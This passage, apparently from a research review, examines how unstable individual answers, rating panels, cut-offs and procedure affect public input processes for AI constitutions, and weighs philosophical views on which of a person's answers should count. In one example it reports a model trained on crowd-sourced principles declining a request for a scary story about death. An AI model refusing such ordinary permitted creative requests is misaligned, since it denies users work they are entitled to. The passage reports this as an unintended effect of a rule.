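Researchers disagree about how often real errors lean one way. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, reviews evidence that voters' errors tend to be systematic, and so add up instead of cancelling out. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, objects instead that political knowledge is unevenly spread, so a poll can reflect some groups' opinions more than others'.

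Random answers can change the collective result even when they cancel out. Suppose 600 people have little time for politics and 400 follow it closely. If everyone understood a question, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second would favour A, which makes 58% overall. But the first group doesn't understand it and answers by coin flip. Its answers split 300 to 300, the second group's split 160 to 240, and A gets 46%. A loses its majority because the first group's preference for A no longer shows in the total, even though nothing biased that group towards B.

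Ghafouri and colleagues think the errors in harm ratings of AI prompts also tend to go in one direction. In their data, less consistent raters tended to give lower ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65), though the way they measured consistency may explain part of this.

### Totals that stay still while people move

Two surveys about AI show how much individuals' answers can change while the overall result stays almost the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from February–March and June–July 2026. Of the 1,320 US adults in the second survey, 1,241 had also answered the first.

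The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, which could easily be chance. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Annenberg did not publish the share who switched. If the correlation was calculated on the five-point scale from "very positive" to "very negative", individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly one point. The average answer moved by about a twentieth of a point.

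The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.55, for a question about building data centres nearby, and this time total opposition rose, from 48.9% to 60.6%. Among the people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so random errors can't explain the change. But some of the rise could be an order effect. The spring survey also asked about AI's impact on medical research, which most people expected to be positive. The summer survey instead asked about areas such as privacy, jobs and the environment, where far more people expected harm than benefit. If those questions came before the one on data centres, they may have made people more critical.

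### Near-ties and cut-offs

Random errors can decide a close vote even when people on both sides are equally likely to make them. Suppose 1,000 people favour A by 510 to 490, and each has a 15% chance of misreporting their preference. On average 507 will say A, but this number has a standard deviation of about 11, so B has roughly a one in four chance of winning. If the true split were 600 to 400, B would have practically no chance.

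AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine AI models gave verdicts on the same items, and the verdicts that started with a thin majority were the most likely to change under pressure. The size of the majority predicted instability better than whether models repeated their own verdicts.

When the cut-off is above 50%, misreporting can also defeat a proposal that has enough true support to pass. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and 70% of people truly support it. If everyone misreports 15% of the time, only 64% will vote for it, and it will fail however many people take part. Misreporting would also lower the score of a widely supported statement in a process like the one in *Collective Constitutional AI*, which used a high cut-off too.

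Many cities let residents vote on which local projects to fund, and the budget limits how many are funded. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the ballots from 460 such votes. At a noise level of 5%, for example, each of a voter's decisions to approve or not approve a project had a 5% chance of being redrawn at random. They did this 100 times at each noise level and checked whether the list of funded projects changed in most runs.

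A common rule funds projects in order, starting with the most approved and skipping any that the remaining money won't cover. Under this rule, 383 of the 460 results stayed the same in most runs even at a noise level of 25%, but 17 changed in most runs at a noise level of 5% or less.

One of the most fragile results came from Warsaw in 2019, where changing 0.24% of approvals usually changed the outcome. Four fairly cheap projects had between 269 and 274 approvals. An expensive one had 268, but too little money was left when its turn came, so the funds went to less popular projects, including one with 209 approvals. A change of two approvals could have put the expensive project ahead of one of the four and got it funded. The project with 209 approvals would then almost certainly have lost its money, even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

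Such chain reactions are usually limited. Across all 460 votes, an average of more than 95% of the winning projects kept their funding, even at the highest noise level. But the noise in these tests was independent and had no particular direction, so a framing effect shared by all voters could change more of the funding decisions.

### Rankings of many close options

A ranking with more options is more likely to contain near-ties. Suppose support for 21 proposals runs from 40% to 60% in steps of one point, and a separate sample of 1,000 people votes on each. Any two neighbouring proposals have about a one in three chance of appearing in the wrong order, but the top proposal is very unlikely to appear below the bottom one.

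In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they could remove to change a ranking of AI models. They used older data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two models, and the votes determine the models' ranking. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

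In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such surprising results affect the scores unusually strongly. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the winner. The finding shows that the top two models were practically tied, but it gives little evidence of how often the ranking would change by chance.

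In another dataset, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing which model ranked first required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made this ranking more robust. But the dataset included only six models, so there were also fewer chances of a near-tie.

Careless votes are a more realistic threat to rankings than missing votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model's rank can change by up to five places if 10% of votes are poor quality. More raters help make rankings stable. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages, rankings typically became stable with 100 to 200 raters, but small gaps between neighbouring systems were still uncertain.

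### A few raters per item

When people label data for AI systems, each item often gets only three to five ratings, or even one. With so few ratings, chance strongly affects which view gets the majority. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel would side with the minority if 60% of the population held one view of an item and 40% held the other.

| Raters | Everyone reports accurately | Everyone misreports 15% of the time |
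|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 37% |
| 25 | 15% | 24% |
| 101 | 2% | 8% |

With five raters, the risk of a different collective result comes mostly from who is on the panel, and unstable answers add only a little. The choice of raters may explain some of the 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, which also used panels of five.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared existing labels, each from a single person, with the majority view of five new raters. The task was to decide whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The new majority agreed with the old label for 83% of the items labelled as contradictions, but for only about 70% of the other items. We might expect even less agreement on questions of value than on what a picture shows.

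Having each person rate many items saves money, but each person's errors are then not independent across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used data in which the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments. They needed 2,500 ratings to show that one simulated AI model was more accurate than another, although 500 seemed enough when they ignored the fact that each person had rated several comments.

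Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings each on half as many items. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons more reproducible. The first paper measured whether repeating an evaluation gave the same ranking, while the second also treated disagreement among raters as part of what a model should match.

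Neither approach to ranking systems guarantees a reliable verdict on any single item. In a ranking, errors on different items can cancel out, but the verdict on one item depends entirely on the people who rated it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different pools of raters disagreed widely on individual items even when a small ranking of AI models stayed the same. A stable overall ranking is therefore of little use to an organisation that wants a rule about one contested case.

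### When the order of votes decides

Some ways of combining answers magnify small changes more than others. Boehmer and colleagues applied four funding rules to the same ballots. At a noise level of 5% or less, 17 results changed in most runs under the simple rule, compared with 75 under a version of the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they approve. Under this method, a single approval can change who pays for a project, and so how much those voters have left for other projects. The result for one city could be fragile under one rule and robust under another, so fragility depends on the rule as well as the votes. The simple rule was more stable, but critics object that it can leave minorities with nothing.

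The procedure can matter even without any noise. The town split evenly between three rankings of coal, gas and wind is an example of a majority cycle: coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal, each by two to one. If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair comes first:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
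| Coal beats gas | Wind beats coal | Wind |
| Gas beats wind | Coal beats gas | Coal |
| Wind beats coal | Gas beats wind | Gas |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome.

Each person in this town has a consistent ranking and would give the same answers every day. The cycle comes from combining those rankings, so asking clearer questions or polling more people with the same mix of views wouldn't remove it. If the town repeated the three votes, each would come out two to one again. With unstable individuals and evenly divided opinion, the winners would instead change from one day to the next.

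Unstable answers can also produce a cycle by chance. If all three pairwise votes are true ties and chance decides each one independently, two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. A cycle with narrow margins is therefore weak evidence of a lasting one.

It isn't clear how common real cycles are. Page and Shapiro suspected that they matter more in theory than in practice, because many democratic assemblies have produced fairly stable policies for years. But they acknowledged that their own data couldn't settle the matter, since surveys that ask whether people favour one policy don't show how they rank several. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how people's rankings arise, a set of AI responses becomes almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of responses grows. One response may still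 beat all the others, because the cycle may involve only responses that lose to it.

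## How far do public input processes for AI depend on their procedure?

The way an organisation asks the public about AI can change which rules it ends up with, but most projects haven't tested by how much. In one small experiment, people strongly preferred one set of rules to another when they compared the whole sets, but showed no clear preference when they rated the rules one at a time. The larger projects each used a single procedure, so we can only estimate from their published figures what a different one would have produced.

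### Writing and voting on statements

Huang and colleagues ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with 1,002 Americans. They used a modified version of Polis and supplied 21 "seed" statements. Participants could add their own statements after voting on 30, or on all those available if there were fewer. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals give 38.

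After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and ones they couldn't understand. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed ideas that this kind of training couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity, so the final result can't show whether many participants wanted that.

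Moderators have to judge when two statements mean the same thing, and they let some near-duplicates through. For example, people voted separately on "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". If chance largely decided who saw which version, comparing the votes on such pairs would show how much small changes of wording mattered. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone could make this comparison.

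The votes could also show how readily people agreed with whatever they read. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. If the shares agreeing with each add up to more than 100%, some people probably agreed with both. Such acquiescence would lower measured polarisation, as would vague statements, and Huang and colleagues take low polarisation as a sign of common ground. On their scale, where 0 means that everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. They acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

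### Two groups and a cut-off

The score that multiplies agreement in the two opinion groups is called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*)

Only "agree" votes raise the score, so a pass lowers it as much as a disagreement does. More groups would mean more terms to multiply, which would lower every score, most of all for statements that divided the new groups.

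With the cut-off at 0.723, a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.720 and fails, while one with 90% and 81% scores 0.729 and passes. The 275 statements received about 139 votes each on average. If half of those came from each group, one vote would shift a group's agreement by more than one percentage point, so a single participant who chose "agree" instead of "pass" could have decided whether a statement became a rule.

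Chance also affected who voted on each statement. Suppose a statement would score 0.75 if every eligible American voted on it. With about 70 votes from each group, it would score below the 0.723 cut-off roughly 30% of the time. A second panel would probably have replaced some of the statements near the cut-off, even if nobody had changed their mind. Statements near the top, where the highest score was 0.96, would have stayed in.

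The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas from the public, matching the number in the constitution that Anthropic was then using for its Claude models. This put the cut-off for support at 0.723. Random slips that lowered every score equally would have lowered the cut-off too, so the same statements would have passed. But this method also meant that the agreement a public proposal needed depended on the length of the company's own document. Huang and colleagues matched the lengths because this made training less likely to fail and the two constitutions easier to compare. They mention other options, such as keeping every statement and giving popular ones more weight in training.

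### The researchers' own examples

Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably did not materially affect the result. The process ended with 275 statements, and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds than other statements.

The final constitution offers some support for this. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) appear in it, alone or merged with participants' statements. Since the median score was 0.70, slightly less than half of all statements can have passed the cut-off, so the seeds don't seem to have had an advantage in the voting. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's existing constitution, but they included ideas that participants might well have suggested anyway, such as not being threatening or aggressive.

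The seeds could also have influenced what people wrote, which the researchers' argument doesn't address. The first participants had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could add anything, and later participants read what those people had written. The researchers included seeds because people in pilots without them were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope, which suggests that seeds do influence what people write.

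The seeds therefore probably affected the form and range of what people proposed. It is unknown whether they also affected the values in the final list. The researchers could have tested this by randomly assigning participants to two separate Polis conversations with different seeds and comparing the rules that each produced.

### From statements to a chatbot

The researchers merged similar statements because leaving them separate would have given some ideas extra weight. For instance, they turned ten statements about objectivity into four. Two or three people made these decisions independently and then settled their differences, which limits the influence of any one person's judgement. But participants never voted on the merged versions. Someone might agree that an AI should be kind and that it should be objective, but hesitate over a rule that demands both.

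The final document had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each document, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, but human raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. If replacing about half the ideas had little effect on those ratings, replacing a few borderline statements would probably have had even less.

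The choice of principles could still matter for particular requests. One of the public's principles favoured the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, while the other model told one. A single exchange can't prove that this principle was the cause, but it illustrates how a rule that sounds harmless in a vote can have effects that few voters would have expected.

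### Ranking responses instead of rules

In its collective alignment study, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a reasoning model that applied the company's Model Spec. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

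Whether 80% agreement is high depends on how consistent people are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot responses after three days. If OpenAI's participants were that inconsistent, and equally so on every pair of responses, each would give their usual answer 80% of the time, and no fixed set of rules could agree with them more often. If they repeated 90% of their choices instead, the limit would be about 95%, leaving considerable room for better rules. OpenAI's study can't show which case applies, because nobody ranked the same responses twice. The company says its methods don't yet capture shifts over time.

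The choice of responses also limited what people could express. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to cover different opinions about the ideal answer and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. Someone who disliked all four could only rank the least bad one highest and explain their view in the comments. People also judged each prompt in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of someone ranking responses to a request for erotica without having to consider children's safety.

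OpenAI tried three ways of turning rankings into rules. In two automated versions, a model either looked for disagreements across large batches of conversations or read one conversation at a time. These two versions produced largely overlapping proposals. In the third, a researcher read people's judgements and drafted the changes. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants cared about an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed.

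A person who ranks a blunt response first may like bluntness in general, or may think it suits that question. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to learn what people want from a rule is to ask them about the rule and its effects on the model, but participants did not review the final proposals.

### The same people, but new responses

The same participants also judged what makes a response good. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released these judgements in *CoVal* in January 2026. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The researchers had prepared these criteria, such as giving arguments on both sides, and participants could add their own.

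Hitzig and colleagues warn that the prepared criteria may have anchored people's answers or left out concerns specific to a prompt. The scoring method could strengthen the prepared criteria's influence. The full version of the dataset weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people judged each prompt, but only the person who added a criterion rated it, so a prepared criterion counts about twice as much as an added one with the same average rating.

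The order of the tasks may matter too. People ranked the responses first, so some may have used the criteria to justify a ranking they had already made. Choice blindness experiments suggest that people can do this sincerely. Showing the criteria first to a random half of participants would test whether the order changes the rankings or the criteria.

In a follow-up, 685 of the original participants returned and 297 new people joined them. The returning participants saw only prompts they had judged before. For each prompt, people ranked the response that had come first in the original study and two rewrites of it, one based on the crowd's criteria and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Nobody compared the same two responses twice, so the follow-up didn't test whether people would repeat their original rankings. Including the original runner-up would have given one repeated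 comparison per prompt.

The follow-up tested whether the criteria could predict new rankings. Individual raters, whether returning or new, preferred the response that the criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As we would expect, the criteria matched the crowd's average ranking more often, on 75% of pairs with the full set of criteria and 76% with a shorter set of up to four per prompt.

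So the criteria capture something that carries over to new people and new responses, but we can't tell from them how stable any individual's values are. A returning participant who preferred the lower-scoring response may have changed their mind or may have disagreed with the rest of the crowd all along. Researchers could distinguish these explanations better by checking whether a person's new rankings fit their own earlier ratings better than they fit other people's ratings.

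### Asking for reasons and values

A rater can prefer one response to another for many reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses ask for clarification. The rater objected that one sounded snarky and told the user to write in English. The preferred response was also longer and more specific, so the choice alone could easily be misread as a preference for detail.

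Asking for reasons can prevent such mistakes, even if the reasons people give aren't always the real ones.

In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed asking people about their values directly and arranging those values in a "moral graph". They tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive prompts, including one about abortion advice. A chatbot interviewed participants about what they thought mattered in the situation and summarised each answer as a value. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. Each positive judgement counts towards an arrow from the first value to the second, and the researchers treat the values that arrows tend to lead to as the wisest for that situation. About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't win.

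This question has people compare values instead of approving them one by one, so it should be harder for every value to win. But each story suggests that the change was an improvement, and people tend to agree with what they read. If different people read the same story in reverse and also saw it as progress, the arrow would be weak evidence of which value they thought wiser. The chatbot's wording could also matter, because participants vote on its summaries of other people's values.

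Bell and colleagues proposed another method, Grounded Constitutional AI, in January 2026. It uses two kinds of existing text: the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another, and general statements about how AI should behave. A language model converts both into short principles, a computer program groups similar principles, and the language model summarises each group.

People mentioned fairness and safety more often in the general statements than in their reasons for particular choices. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons, and words related to safety in 10.7% and 2.5%. Bell and colleagues explain that chatbots already avoid most unfair or dangerous responses, so people comparing ordinary responses have little reason to mention those problems. The texts came from different people in different projects, so this isn't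 a controlled comparison. But it suggests that a process like Huang and colleagues', which asks for general statements, would draw more comments about fairness and safety than one that asks people to compare everyday responses. OpenAI partly avoided the problem by choosing prompts on sensitive subjects.

### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues tested their method against Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices without using their reasons. Each method produced a constitution of ten principles. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people saw both constitutions in full, in random order. In the second, 50 people rated six principles one at a time, three from each constitution, without seeing either full constitution.

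Of the people who compared the full lists, 41 personally preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the one from the older method. The result was almost the same when they chose for the US population. But people who rated single principles gave slightly higher scores on average to those from the older method (4.57 out of 5 for personal use, compared with 4.44). That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were most of the other differences.

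This resembles Hsee's finding that people can judge options differently when they see them together, although the two surveys here asked different questions. The ten principles from the older method are nearly all about clear, detailed and relevant answers. Each is hard to object to, but none covers safety or fairness, and someone rating a single principle can't see what the list leaves out. Accuracy, for instance, was the most common reason people gave for preferring one constitution, but the principle about accuracy ranked only tenth out of twenty when people rated principles one at a time.

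Participants in Huang and colleagues' study voted on statements one at a time and never compared finished constitutions. Their approval of individual statements doesn't guarantee that they would have approved of the full constitution, especially since the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Half of the new constitution came from general statements about AI, which the older method didn't use. Those statements may explain why people preferred the new constitution, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for reasons produces better principles. A constitution based only on the reasons would make a fairer comparison. Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only a candidate constitution, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

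### How principles are phrased

After people agree on a value, someone still has to phrase it for training. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 185 principles, including ones from Anthropic's constitution and from Huang and colleagues' participants. They gave a small language model, Llama-3-8B, one principle at a time and had it use that principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations. The model chose the same response as people 57.8% of the time.

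Positively worded principles, which describe what a response should be, matched people's choices more often than those that describe what it should avoid. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high, so if negative principles matched 55% of the time, positive ones would match about 61% of the time. The paper interprets this as a match being 27% more likely, but the 27% increase is in the odds, not the probability. Principles about traits, such as being reliable, matched slightly less often than those about specific behaviour, with an odds ratio of 0.95, or a difference of about one percentage point.

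However, the researchers compared different principles, not different wordings of the same one. A principle about respecting human rights and one about avoiding medical advice differ in much more than whether they are positive. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to write each principle both ways, such as "most reliable" and "least unreliable", and use both versions on the same conversations.

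The pattern was different after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's constitution and had another model compare its responses with those of the original model. The trained model did best on several negatively worded principles and worst mainly on positive, more abstract ones. For example, it won 63% of comparisons on avoiding threats and aggression but only 26% on friendliness. The training conversations were all about avoiding harm, which could explain some of this gap. Still, the wording that best predicts what people choose may not be the wording a model learns most easily. More than half of the principles from Huang and colleagues' process were positive, so their wording could affect how closely a model follows them.

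Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained a model on only 15 of the 58 principles. It outperformed the model trained on all 58 in two of three safety tests and did slightly worse in the third. Many principles in a long constitution may therefore be redundant, at least for safety, and including or excluding one borderline statement may often make little difference.

### Which effects did each project test?

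The projects differed in which parts of their procedures they randomised and which they measured. In the table, "measured" means that the researchers compared results without randomly assigning people to the alternatives.

| Project | Randomised | Measured | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No choice about wording, seeds or scoring | Agreement in each opinion group; effects of the two constitutions on a model | Seeds, moderation, cut-off, repeated votes |
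| OpenAI | No choice about how to ask or draft rules | Agreement with different parts of the rules; overlap between two automated drafting methods | Other models as ranker, repeated rankings, participants' views of the proposals |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Which four of the generated responses people ranked | New against returning participants; full against shortened criteria | Anchoring, task order, repeated rankings |
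| Klingefjord and colleagues | No comparison of different interviewers or story directions | Whether participants felt represented and thought the result fair | Chatbot's wording, direction of the stories |
| Bell and colleagues | Whole constitutions or single principles; order of the two constitutions | Themes in general statements and in reasons for choices | Separate effect of reasons, ratification |
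| Kyrychenko and colleagues | Order in which the model saw the two responses | Positive against negative and trait against behaviour wording | Rewording of the same principle, other models as evaluator |

### Repeated questions and second panels

None of these projects asked the same people the same question again after a delay, and none had a second, independent panel produce its own rules. Hitzig and colleagues came closest with their 297 new participants, but those people tested criteria that the first panel had written or rated. Deliberative forums do repeat their questions, but with a briefing and discussion in between.

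Some work from later in 2026 uses the language of public participation without consulting the public. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) had AI personas debate possible reasons for people's existing choices, then derived principles from the debate. AI judges preferred the resulting constitutions to those from other methods. The method may help to explain past choices, but it provides no new evidence about what people want.

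Other researchers have repeated questions, but on a very small scale and not to write rules. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so with ten people, and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one rater score some AI-generated images again after six months. The rater's two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54, and most changes were between neighbouring scores. One person's ratings can't show what is typical, but a public input process could repeat a few questions in the same way with little extra effort.

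*Living constitutions*, from November 2026, proposes reviewing an AI constitution at regular intervals. A provision would count as contested only if informed discussion hadn't resolved the disagreement, the disagreement was between social groups rather than individuals, and it concerned values rather than facts. The constitution would then include the minority's version beside the main one. So far the proposal has been tested in a simulation but not with people. In the simulation, the constitution remained stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee.

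Regular reviews would show whether a disagreement lasts, but they might not show whether individuals keep giving the same answers. If the committee's members and the text both change between reviews, a different result could come from new people, new wording or a real change of mind. Asking returning members to vote on the old text before they discuss a new one would help distinguish these causes.

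## Which answer should count when a person's answers differ?

Suppose the volunteer from the kidney study chooses between the same two patients on five days. On Monday they glance at the descriptions and choose Patient B. On Tuesday and Wednesday they choose A. On Thursday they spend an hour reading about transplants and discussing the case with others, then choose B. On Friday, at the end of a long session, they choose A. Their first answer and the one they gave after the most thought are both B, while their latest and most frequent answers are A. Every rule for picking one depends on an assumption about why the answers changed, so a rule that suits one kind of change can be wrong for another.

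### The first, the latest or the most frequent

The best argument for counting the first answer is that nobody has influenced it yet. Later answers may reflect tiredness, earlier questions or a one-sided briefing. Counting the first answer also stops organisers from asking again until they get the answer they want. But a first answer to an unfamiliar question is often hasty, and on Plott's account of how people discover their preferences, it is the most likely to be impulsive.

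One reason to count the latest answer is that people are entitled to change their minds. A new will replaces an old one, and a patient who withdraws consent to an operation doesn't have to prove that they thought harder the second time. People can also draw on everything they have learned by the time they give their latest answer. But if someone's answers vary at random, the latest is no better than the others, and if other people sway them easily, counting the latest answer favours whoever spoke to them last.

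Counting the most frequent answer makes sense if the person has a settled view and sometimes slips. Someone who reports their real view 70% of the time will give it in at least three of five independent answers 84% of the time. But the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that the count depends on which situations the researcher includes. If the volunteer had answered three more times after a discussion, B might have won. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may decide best in a situation that rarely occurs. The volunteer thought carefully before only one answer, and a simple count gives it no more weight than Friday's.

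### Answers that survive reflection

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, a method for improving on people's initial moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from "considered judgments", which people make when they know enough, are calm and have nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. The person then looks for general principles that fit their judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing, and continue until their principles and judgments agree.

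Suppose the volunteer starts with the principle that the kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life. This favours Patient B, who would gain 10 more years than A, but the volunteer thinks A's elderly dependent matters too. They could drop that judgment, or amend the principle so that each dependent counts as 12 extra years. The amended principle favours A, but it also implies that a patient with four children should come before a patient with no dependents who would gain 40 more years. If that seems wrong, the volunteer has to revise either the principle or a judgment again.

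In a narrow reflective equilibrium, people only remove inconsistencies from the views they started with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields. The volunteer might ask whether counting dependents treats childless people's lives as less valuable. Ideally, people would consider every plausible principle and argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

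Under reflective equilibrium, Thursday's answer would therefore be only a starting point, and the volunteer might end up with a verdict and reasons they hadn't given all week.

Setting aside hesitant judgments could remove many of the judgments in dispute, because people change their answers mostly in close cases, where they are also likely to hesitate. It can also protect bad views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who has a faint sense that equality matters. Discarding that hesitant judgment would leave this person with nothing to weigh against the firmer ones.

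Philosophers also disagree about whether the views a person started with deserve extra weight. Catherine Elgin favours them by default, while Michael DePaul allows that a person might convert to entirely different views. Anyone using the method therefore still has to choose between earlier and later answers. The method also does not guarantee a single result, since someone who met the arguments in a different order might settle on different principles.

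On informed-preference views, what counts is what a person would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. The two selves can need different things, since your fully informed self has no use for a book about transplants but might want you to read one.

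These views explain why a misinformed answer shouldn't count, without appealing to anyone else's values. But they are mainly about what is good for the person who holds the preferences, so using them to decide which stranger should get a kidney goes beyond their main subject.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in the way these views require. To compare two lives, the informed self has to know what living each one is like, but some lives feel the way they do partly because the person doesn't know the alternatives. Someone who remembers living in a big city can't fully experience the life of a person who has never left a remote religious community. If the informed self instead experiences each life separately, it may rank them differently each time, and we would again have to choose between conflicting answers.

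Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that information also changes the person who takes it in, so what someone ends up wanting can depend on the order in which they learn things. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper describes another of its arguments, that a person's good must connect with what they care about. A fully informed version of someone might care about quite different things, and then it is unclear why the actual person should take its advice.

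These objections are most serious when people compare whole ways of life. A volunteer comparing two patients needs only a few facts and arguments, and researchers can randomize their order to see whether it changes people's verdicts. If it does, the groups that saw different orders are still equally well informed, so information can't settle which verdict should count.

### Should neither answer count?

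If a trivial change of wording reverses someone's answer, perhaps we shouldn't trust either version. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue for something close to this. His target was moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

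1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need other beliefs to justify them.
2. Where framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable.
3. Framing affects them in many situations.
4. We should be aware of this.
5. Therefore, in those situations, we need other beliefs to justify our moral intuitions.

The second premise is based on people giving inconsistent answers. If someone says that diverting the trolley is wrong when the question mentions killing, but acceptable when it mentions saving, one of those answers must be mistaken, because the act is the same. The conclusion is not that the intuitions are false, and a good argument could still support one of them. So neither of the volunteer's answers should count until they can support it.

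Demaree-Cotton replies that framing effects support Sinnott-Armstrong's argument only if they are likely to determine what a person concludes. In one experiment, participants read about a seller who lied about a car's defect to a stranger and to a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought that lying to a friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of these judgments would have been the same in either order. Across the experiments in the review, the figure is about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error, so the effects may be too small to support his argument.

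The 80% figure is probably too high because it comes from comparing separate groups, a method Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong criticised. Several frames may also influence a judgment at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, at least one would do so 49% of the time. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility but notes that nobody had tested how such frames combine.

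Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that a person can also be consistently wrong. Suppose 20% of people change their yes-or-no verdict when the frame changes, and each frame is equally common. Those people are wrong half the time, so their errors make up 10% of all answers. The other 80% could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Framing experiments can reveal some errors, but they can't show that the stable answers are correct.

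Another reply is that we can identify many of the unstable judgments. Order mainly affects judgments about borderline moral cases, and Demaree-Cotton notes that, outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or the issue affects them personally. Unstable judgments about trolley cases are therefore a weak reason to distrust someone's conviction that torturing a child is wrong. But this reply doesn't help with close cases, because those are the ones where we have reason to distrust our judgments.

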